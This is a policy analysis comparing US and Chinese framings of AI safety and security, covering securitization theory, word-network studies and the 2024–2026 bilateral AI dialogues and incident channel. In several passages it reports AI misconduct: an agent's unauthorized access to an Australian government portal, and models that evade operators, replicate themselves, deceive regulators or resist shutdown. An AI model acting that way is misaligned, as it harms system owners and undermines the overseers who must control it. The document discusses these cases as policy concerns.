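Cyberattacks are both a catastrophic risk and an ordinary concern of security agencies. A government that stops criminals from using AI to shut down hospitals serves both safety and security. This is why the United States has gone furthest on cyber risk, with classified tests, a clearinghouse for software flaws and the action against Fable. The two aims can still conflict, because an intelligence agency that uses an AI model to find a software flaw may want to keep the flaw secret for spying, even though everyone who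 uses the software needs a patch.

Biological weapons should be a similar case, because neither government would benefit if terrorists could make pathogens more easily. Yet neither has a binding test for whether AI models would help them do so. There is little sign that officials weighed such a test against competition and rejected it, which suggests that they neglected the risk rather than subordinated it to competition. This is more hopeful, because either government could add the test without changing its main priorities.

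The claim that safety comes second fits loss of control best. There is no foreign enemy to blame, and the most direct precautions, such as longer testing or a pause in training, slow a developer down. A conflict with competition is therefore hard to avoid, and in September Trump chose competition. China names the danger more openly in its guidance than the United States does in its policy, but it has not yet made a company give up anything because of that danger.

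A government that appears to put competition ahead of safety may not believe the danger is real. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and someone who sees no danger isn't knowingly giving up safety to compete. The result may be the same, but the remedy would differ. Better evidence might persuade a leader who doubts the danger, while one who accepts it and keeps racing would need some assurance that the rival would slow down too.

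## Where do the two framings really differ?

The framings differ most in what they protect and in the role they give companies, and both differences affect what officials do. Chinese doctrine protects the Communist Party's rule together with the country, while American policy protects the nation and its lead over rivals. Chinese companies mostly carry out security policy, while American companies also help shape it. The contrast between a lasting Chinese doctrine and short-lived American policies is weaker than it looks, and some other differences are mostly in vocabulary.

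### What the word networks measured

Guo and Zhang measured the difference most directly, finding a contrast between "stability" in Chinese texts and "robustness" in American ones. They built separate word networks for the United States, China and the European Union. Their program moved a 15-word window along each text and linked terms that appeared in it together more often than chance would predict, counting fixed phrases such as "high risk" as one word. A few central words, such as "AI" and "safety", could also keep links on frequency alone.

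They then calculated three scores:

- *Degree centrality* is the share of the other words in the network that a word links to.
- *Eigenvector centrality* is high when a word's neighbours also have high scores, so it picks out influential clusters.
- *Normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI) compares how often two words share a window with how often they would by chance. Zero means no more than chance, and 1 means that the words always appear together.

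NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂P(x, y), where P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both.

| Score | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector scores | "education" (0.437), "employment" and "finance" (0.401 each) | "generation/synthesis" (0.484), "labelling" (0.460), "content" (0.421) |
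| Closest neighbours of "safety" or *anquan* by NPMI | "robustness" (0.383), "reliability" (0.342) | "stability" (0.242), "evaluation" (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments regulate different things under the same name. In their account, Americans treat AI as an engineering system that each sector should make reliable, while the Chinese state treats it as social infrastructure that must not disturb public order.

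The figures support this less well than Guo and Zhang suggest. Each network has about fifty words, so a degree of 0.388 means that "risk" links to 19 of the other 49. *Anquan* links to 14, and so does "safety" in the American network. The Chinese word is no better connected than the English one, even though it also means "security". Guo and Zhang give more weight to its position, because it alone connects technical words such as "model" and "data" directly to "society" and "governance". That is a better argument, but a word that means both "safety" and "security" would tend to link to both kinds of word anyway.

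The finding about robustness seems to rest on a single use of the word. If the window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15, so each probably occurs once in the whole American sample, close to "safety". NPMI gives high scores to rare pairings like these. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety", while "robustness" shares only 14, yet "harm" gets less than half the score. The Chinese result has more support, since "stability" occurs about nine times, nearly always near *anquan*. By number of shared windows, the closest listed neighbour is "harm" in the American texts and "society" in the Chinese ones, which is still a contrast but a milder one.

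The paper also doesn't list the American texts it used, and it names only one, Biden's October 2023 executive order. The most frequent American term is "automated system", with 209 uses. "Privacy" appears 72 times and "discrimination" 49, compared with 26 for "safety" and 25 for "security". None of the leading American terms refers to weapons, adversaries or the armed forces. A sample that included much of NSM-25 or the Action Plan would be unlikely to produce these results, so the texts were probably mostly about civil rights and consumer protection.

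The Chinese sample has a similar problem. The words with the highest eigenvector scores are those for generating, labelling and adding, along with "content" and "service provider". Together they closely match the Chinese rule that providers must add labels to AI-generated content. That one rule may account for much of what Guo and Zhang interpret as state control of information.

The samples also seem small. Judging by the published scores, there were about 2,000 windows for the United States and 6,200 for China, though Biden's order alone is much longer than 2,000 words. The program probably discarded most ordinary words before counting, in which case a window meant to cover one clause could span several sentences.

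At most, the networks show how civilian regulators wrote about AI up to 2025. They are weak evidence about the national security framings. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts don't show how officials enforce them.

Other evidence suggests that the two countries sometimes mean the same thing. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by officials and leading experts. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. American senators warned that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and witnesses told them about loss of control. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection can't show how common these views are. But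 a model copying itself to another computer means the same thing in both countries, whatever else *anquan* covers.

### The Party's rule and the nation's lead

In *Towards a global security studies*, Nyman (2023) traced the idea of security through 140 Chinese texts written between 1926 and 2022 and found two lasting differences from the concept most Western scholars use. First, Chinese leaders protect the party-state, not just the state, and even the armed forces answer to the Party. Second, the threats these leaders fear are not mainly foreign.

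The presidency passed from Biden's party to Trump's in January 2025. Unlike Chinese doctrine, neither president's AI memorandum treats a change of ruling party as a danger to national security. American policy protects the country and its lead in AI.

These aims would probably produce different policies even if the balance of power changed. If China overtook the United States in every field of AI, its regulators would still test chatbots for subversive answers, because leading the world wouldn't protect the Party from criticism at home. American officials, by contrast, would lose much of their reason for restricting China's access to chips if China fell far behind, because it would no longer threaten the US lead.

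The difference matters less for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since a mass-casualty attack would harm what each government wants to protect. It matters much more for a very persuasive model, because Chinese officials would have to treat a chatbot that turned people against the Party as a security threat even if everything it said was true.

### Disorder at home and rivals abroad

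In 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests, Deng Xiaoping declared that "stability overrides everything". According to Nyman, Chinese leaders in the 1990s spoke of stability when dealing with unrest at home and of security when dealing with other countries, but they gradually merged the two ideas. Under Xi, officials warn of "risk chain reactions", in which trouble online turns into unrest offline, or a struggle abroad threatens stability at home.

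Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made China anxious both about losing ground to the United States and about its ideological and regime security. Better Chinese models would address the first concern but not the second, since a Chinese chatbot can also give unwelcome answers, so Beijing regulated its own industry as well.

American officials usually place the threat abroad. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), a literature review, notes that both Trump's and Biden's national security strategies treated China as the greatest challenge. The FBI has called China the biggest security threat in the use of AI because of its cyberattacks and spying.

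The difference in framing affects which tools officials use. When the Commerce Department worried about a flaw in Fable's safeguards, it restricted access by nationality. A Chinese regulator with the same worry would be more likely to start with the provider's registration and its duty to monitor users.

Still, both governments pay attention to AI at home and abroad. Zeng (2025) found in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* that Chinese thinking about military AI includes admiration for American leadership and a wish to catch up more than to overtake. On the US side, NSPM-11 treats dependence on an American vendor as a danger, and the September accord deals with American models that break into systems on their own.

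The two framings also influence each other. Heeks and He report Zeng's earlier argument that when either country talks about AI as a security matter, it encourages the other to do the same, which puts both on a dangerous path. If so, some of the Chinese framing is a reaction to Washington and would soften if American policy did. China's concern with disorder at home probably wouldn't soften, because it is much older than the rivalry over AI.

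### A permanent condition and an exception

Nyman describes Xi's doctrine as permanent securitization. Officials now have to find and prevent threats in advance, whereas older policies aimed to keep order when trouble arose. The Party has set up national security commissions at every level down to the village, and by 2017 Beijing alone had 850,000 security volunteers. Under the 2025 emergency plan, officials must likewise monitor AI before anything has gone wrong.

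American measures look like exceptions to ordinary policy more often than Chinese ones do. The export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, ended after 18 days. But US chip controls have lasted since 2022, and Vuori's 2024 book on Chinese security policy, *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, points out that most states have written national security into ordinary law. American officials can refuse an export licence without declaring an emergency.

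In practice, a company can more often work towards ending an American measure than a Chinese one. Anthropic could negotiate over the export controls and ask a court to strike down the Pentagon's designation. A Chinese provider's duties to file, test and monitor have no end date, so it cannot negotiate a return to normal.

Either approach could help or hinder efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Permanent monitoring suits a danger that develops slowly, such as models that get steadily better at evading their operators, because officials who wait for an emergency may act too late. But if almost everything is a security matter, officials can't use the label to decide what to look at first.

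The label may not explain much about Chinese AI policy either. In a book reviewed by the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs, Zeng argues that economic priorities drive the policy more than security does, and that the policy is not a unified plan from the top. The reviewer found the book's evidence for many motives strong but was less convinced that the policy lacks unity.

### Does securitization theory fit China?

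A permanent doctrine fits poorly with a theory about exceptional measures. If security is already the norm and the audience can't refuse, a leader seems to gain little by persuading anyone. Nyman argues that the theory, like the rest of the field, relies on a narrow idea of national security drawn from European and American experience, so it counts only certain kinds of speech.

Wæver's advice to return issues to ordinary politics also fits China poorly. Vuori traces it to worries about democracy in Europe in the late 1980s. Taking an issue off the security agenda can open it to parliament, the press and the courts in a democracy, but in China the Party would still decide it.

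Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, adapted the theory to states that are not democracies. Leaders there also talk about threats to survival, but they don't always want permission for something new. Vuori distinguishes five purposes:

- putting an issue on the agenda
- justifying a future action
- justifying a past one
- controlling people
- deterring an opponent

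A leader who wants to deter a foreign government needs it to believe the threat, and one who wants to control local officials needs them to obey, but neither leader needs a vote. Zeng's account of Beijing mobilizing local governments and companies fits control much better than a request for permission.

Vuori also answers the worry that a Chinese audience can't refuse. Leaders who act without justifying themselves may lose trust and popular support, so they have a reason to persuade people even when they don't need formal consent. Local officials and ministries also have their own interests and can work against the leadership's political line, as mayors did with their AI parks.

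Vuori rejects the charge of imposing Western ideas, arguing that using a foreign method is different from judging a country by foreign values, and that trying a theory in unfamiliar places is a good way to test it. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* lists studies that show how widely scholars have applied securitisation theory, though wide use doesn't prove a good fit.

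Because Vuori's version offers five purposes to choose from, a researcher could fit almost any official warning into the theory, and Vuori warns against stretching concepts in this way. A stricter test, also in his work, is whether an issue has gained a new status that brings new rights and duties. This test seems the most useful for AI because it works the same way in both countries and doesn't require knowing what an audience thinks. By this test, China has securitized the political content of chatbots but not loss of control, which appears mainly in guidance. The United States briefly securitized foreigners' access to Fable.

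Nyman would prefer scholars to start from each country's own history of the concept of security. This approach better explains why a chatbot's answers count as a security matter in China, but it provides no common measure for comparing China with the United States.

### What survives a change of leader

NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months, while Xi's doctrine has been in place since 2014. The comparison unfairly favors China, because Xi has been in power the whole time and the American presidency has changed hands three times.

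Nyman's history shows that Chinese leaders also replace one another's concepts. In the late 1990s Jiang Zemin launched a "new security concept" about peaceful cooperation with other countries, whose name left out the word "national". Under Hu Jintao, the Party brought the word back with "comprehensive national security", which covered terrorism and, after the SARS epidemic, disease. Xi then introduced his own version and called it new and uniquely Chinese, and his successor may well replace it.

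In each country, a central concern has stayed the same through these changes. In China it is protecting the party-state, which Nyman finds under all three leaders, and in the United States it is leadership in AI. Trump's 2019 executive order called "continued American leadership in AI" a matter "of paramount importance" to national security (quoted in Glišin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Security Strategies of the USA and China*). Biden made leadership the first aim of NSM-25, and Trump returned to it in the Action Plan.

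Measures against catastrophic risk are not central to either country's framing. US testing arrangements have changed since 2024. AISI had a new name and a different list of tasks in 2025, and other agencies had a classified cyber benchmark in 2026. China's guidance has been steadier, but a new leader could abandon it without changing a law.

### Companies as subjects and as partners

According to Heeks and He, most scholars think American companies and security agencies both promote AI as a security contest, while in China the state does so to get others to focus on AI. In the theory's terms, an American company can make the claim, but a Chinese company is usually the audience for it.

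The best-known American example is the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which warned in 2021 that the United States was not prepared to compete with China. Critics accuse technology companies of exaggerating the Chinese threat to escape regulation and win public money. Heeks and He note that some of these critics still think the fear is partly genuine. The accusation also fits some companies less well than others, such as Anthropic, whose chief executive called for a slowdown in the same essay where he warned of a Chinese lead.

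Chinese law has required companies to protect state security since 1993. Nyman adds that Party officials responsible for national security work inside nominally private companies. "Service provider" is one of the best-connected Chinese terms in Guo and Zhang's network, while their list of leading American terms has no word for the company responsible for a system.

The difference between the framings affects what each government can learn about a dangerous model. Chinese regulators can demand test results as a condition of approval, so they could ask about biological weapons by adding a question to an existing form. American officials depend more on agreements, which a company can refuse or negotiate. Companies may give them more help in return, as Anthropic did after the Fable episode.

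The contrast has limits, because each government also needs its companies. Chinese developers helped write the standard their chatbots must meet, and the Pentagon has awarded Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle contracts worth billions of dollars. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed that an American partner can quickly become a target.

### Differences that are mostly wording

A difference in wording matters if officials would act differently after adopting the other country's word. By that standard, the difference between "robustness" and "stability" matters little. An American engineer who had to prove that a model was "stable" would probably run much the same tests as for "robustness". A Chinese provider would still have to keep subversive answers out of its chatbot if the rules called this "robustness".

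NSPM-11, the newest American text on military AI, uses language close to Xi's in calling for AI that is reliable and controllable. Both governments want control in two senses: operators must be able to correct a system, and outsiders must not be able to take it away. The second aim motivates both China's push for domestic technology and Trump's vendor clause.

The important difference here is that Beijing mainly fears foreign governments will cut off its chips and software, while the Pentagon has to worry about a supplier in its own country. Beijing therefore builds domestic replacements, which takes years and a great deal of money. The Pentagon can change a contract or buy from several companies at once.

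## Can governments with these framings reduce AI risk together?

China and the United States can probably reduce AI risk together on narrow matters where the same event would hurt both. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. By late November they had published almost nothing about how the channel would work, and the only evidence of an agreement on military AI was an American official's description of it.

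### From Geneva to Beijing

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023, acknowledging that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations but did not join the governments' statement at that year's Seoul summit. American and Chinese officials held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

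The nuclear agreement didn't require a shared idea of AI safety, because an accidental nuclear war would destroy what each government wants to protect. It also required little sacrifice, since neither leader is likely to have wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders can't easily check compliance, because a president who always follows a computer's advice is still formally in control. When Trump rescinded NSM-25, he almost certainly ended a US rule that kept humans involved in nuclear decisions, so the agreement now has less support in written US policy.

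Scientists from the two countries went further in unofficial talks in Beijing, where they named "red lines" for AI, including autonomous replication and deceiving regulators. Their statement doesn't bind either government.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after the summit but had announced few details by July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less hopeful, noting that the new Board of Trade would cover only "non-sensitive goods", which left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

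Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argued that talking to China was a matter of "self-preservation". Chow reports that Chu said dialogue would let Americans see China's successes and failures in AI, and understand its vulnerabilities well enough to exploit them. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little.

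### Two accounts of the September agreement

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that trade negotiators from the two countries met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and also discussed AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the White House's wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

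| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

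The difference in dates is trivial, since China's Commerce Ministry also described the deadline as the end of November. The disagreement over terminology is about what Xi accepted. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position. Beijing neither adopted the term nor openly contradicted Trump.

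The Commerce Ministry also gave details missing from the White House's short announcement. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would set up the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This puts the dialogue under senior leaders who already meet on trade, but ties talks about dangerous AI to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might end too, and until then either side could be tempted to trade a safety commitment for lower tariffs.

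The leaders' comments differed more than the two texts did. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun added that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Trump has since said he opposes any "globalist regulation". This disagreement could prevent a treaty, but the two governments can still warn each other about an accident without agreeing on who should set global AI rules.

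Neither government's text names any danger or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody outside the talks knows what would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would have to report.

### What the governments might exchange

Bessent has given the most detailed agenda. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, he said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep the technology under human control, and notify each other of serious incidents. He had also said in September that they might discuss protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

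Bessent's agenda covers both misuse and loss of control, so it goes well beyond the cyber focus of Trump's June order. China has not published a matching list. Xi's remarks about human control and malicious use are compatible with the agenda but don't commit Beijing to exchanging anything.

An incident channel could help keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If a similar agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably suspect the NSA. US officials could quickly call to explain that a company had lost control of its agent and was shutting it down.

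The American government would have to know about the intrusion first, so the channel depends on companies reporting their failures to it. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, but a government that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could give the same one. Logs of the agent's actions would be more convincing, but they might reveal how the model works or which flaws the agent exploited. The two governments would need to decide in advance what evidence they could share.

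Exchanging testing methods is harder in some fields than in others. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, and the United States has little reason to show a rival how it measures hacking ability. Sharing tests of whether a model resists being switched off would reveal much less about weapons.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to China's state news agency, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report from that day, reported that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled.

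The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* says Bessent didn't make clear whether any written mechanism existed. Xi's published remarks are consistent with Bessent's account, but they concern human control of AI in general.

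The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the agreement in three ways in the same interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched" without a human. The broadest version would bar a drone from choosing a target alone, while the narrowest would allow it once a person had approved the operation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would fit much more easily with the narrowest version.

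"Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike and may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said China's armed forces had tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

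Bessent's statement that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" is hard to accept if faster decisions win battles, because each side would worry that keeping humans involved put it at a disadvantage. The nuclear agreement is easier to keep because a few extra minutes of human judgment might prevent a mistaken launch, which usually matters more than speed.

In the same interview, Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said America's best defence was for its laboratories to stay ahead. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that Trump promised "joint guardrails" but told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". After the summit, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration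 had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to chips.

Congress could write limits on military AI into law without waiting for China. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces and maintain soldiers' own skills, but neither has passed.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session promised for November took place. The Korea Times wrote in September that "the next exchange" was probably the meeting between Trump and Xi. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's description suggests a separate session led by He and Bessent, but there was no public account of one by 24 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

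### Which dangers appear in both countries' documents

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects that the two governments could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included laws, standards, policies and company papers. They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled passages by risk and by method of governance, which produced 430 quotations. Two of them then independently judged how much the countries agreed on each subject, and the team discussed any differences between the two judgments. "Strong" overlap meant most of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant the evidence mostly showed different understandings.

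| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; unexplainable systems; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

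Dangerous capabilities is the most important category for catastrophic risk. Its overlap was rated "moderate", but the level varied widely within the category. Chinese and American documents had fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although the American ones mentioned them more often. Both countries also worried about AI-written malware and the theft of model weights. The Chinese documents contained only some evidence of concern about models that replicate themselves or evade human control, and little about persuasion as a dangerous capability. American companies discussed both topics much more.

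Even where the countries named the same danger, they often tested for different things. A Chinese government-affiliated institute tested models on hazardous chemicals as one of more than twenty items, under "content security", the same heading as gambling and pornography. Under Biden's 2023 order, the question was how much more an AI model would help a weapon maker than the internet already did. A model could do well on the Chinese test by refusing to discuss dangerous chemicals, yet still give a great deal of help to someone who removed its safeguards. Officials exchanging test results could therefore both report that a model was safe and mean different things.

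The study did not formally measure how consistently the researchers labelled the documents, so its ratings are informed judgments. The American evidence is also dated, because about 85 per cent of the quotations came from executive branch documents, especially Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this but expect some continuity between administrations.

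Later policy mostly supports the study's findings on dangerous capabilities, since Trump's Action Plan and his task force both addressed weapons risks. China's safety framework, which came out after the study's analysis was finished, also addresses loss of control, so the overlap on that danger is probably greater now than the study found.

The researchers recommend that officials discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They also recommend separate talks on technical standards for commercial products, limited to matters unrelated to national security. Separating the talks seems wise because engineers could agree on how to test a customer service system for reliability before the two governments trust each other on cyberweapons.

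### Empty agreements or narrow deals?

The two governments protect different things, so any agreement between them might be empty. Their use of the phrase "strategic stability" supports this view. In May the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described a relationship of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September both governments had added "respect". They now use the same wording, but the Council on Foreign Relations observed after the May summit that they define the phrase differently.

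The same could easily happen with the term "AI incident." Under China's emergency guide, large-scale AI misinformation may already count as the most serious kind of incident. If an American chatbot persuaded many Chinese users that the Party should give up power, Beijing might want to use the new channel to demand action. Washington would see that as a request for censorship and might take the next call less seriously.

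But the governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on specific events instead of broad concepts. They could promise to call each other when an AI agent has broken into computers in the other country, or when a model has copied itself to a machine its developer doesn't control.

The opposite prediction is that shared dangers are enough for narrow deals. The nuclear agreement is one example. Siddiqui and colleagues cite another from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety to prevent unintended detonations. Neither superpower had to trust the other's intentions in general, because an accidental explosion in either country would have been bad for both.

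A shared danger isn't always enough to make cooperation possible, though. Both governments would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a pathogen, but the tests that reveal this risk may also contain information about making weapons. Cooperating on loss of control is even harder, because the most useful promise might be to delay a model, and each government would fear that the other was secretly continuing. Warnings about past incidents avoid much of this difficulty. They don't require anyone to slow down, and they can be useful even if they cover only some incidents.

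The prediction that the governments will make narrow deals therefore seems more convincing, at least for accidents and terrorism. The governments protect different things, which makes it hard to agree on political content, but competition is a bigger obstacle to cooperation on catastrophic risk. Even if Beijing adopted Washington's framing and worried only about the nation and its lead, it would still hide its best test results from its main rival.
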